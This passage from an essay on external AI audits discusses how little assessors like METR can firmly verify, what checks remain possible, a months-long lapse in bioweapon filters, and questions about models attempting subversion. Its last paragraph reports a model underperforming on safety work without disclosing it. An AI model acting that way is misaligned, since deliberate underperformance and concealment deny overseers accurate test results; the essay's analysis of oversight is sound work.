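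### Little to verify

The hardest objection to answer is that an assessor with complete access, total independence and plenty of staff can still have nothing firm to check. METR saw far more than any outsider had before, but its best estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the limit is 2, an assessor with that range can't disprove a company's claim to be above or below it. When METR's access was announced, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

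In the meantime, assessors can still count survey answers, compare a public report with the private one, and check whether a filter is running as the company says. Anthropic's bioweapon filters missed contractors' chats for eleven months, and someone with access to the logs and a reason to be suspicious could have found this much sooner. Apollo's question about whether models have attempted subversion inside OpenAI is also a factual one, but answering it requires complete logs.

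A model's effort can affect its test results, a problem accountants do not face with the things they measure. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on some safety work without disclosing it, so a test result can be too low even when the company and the assessor are both honest.
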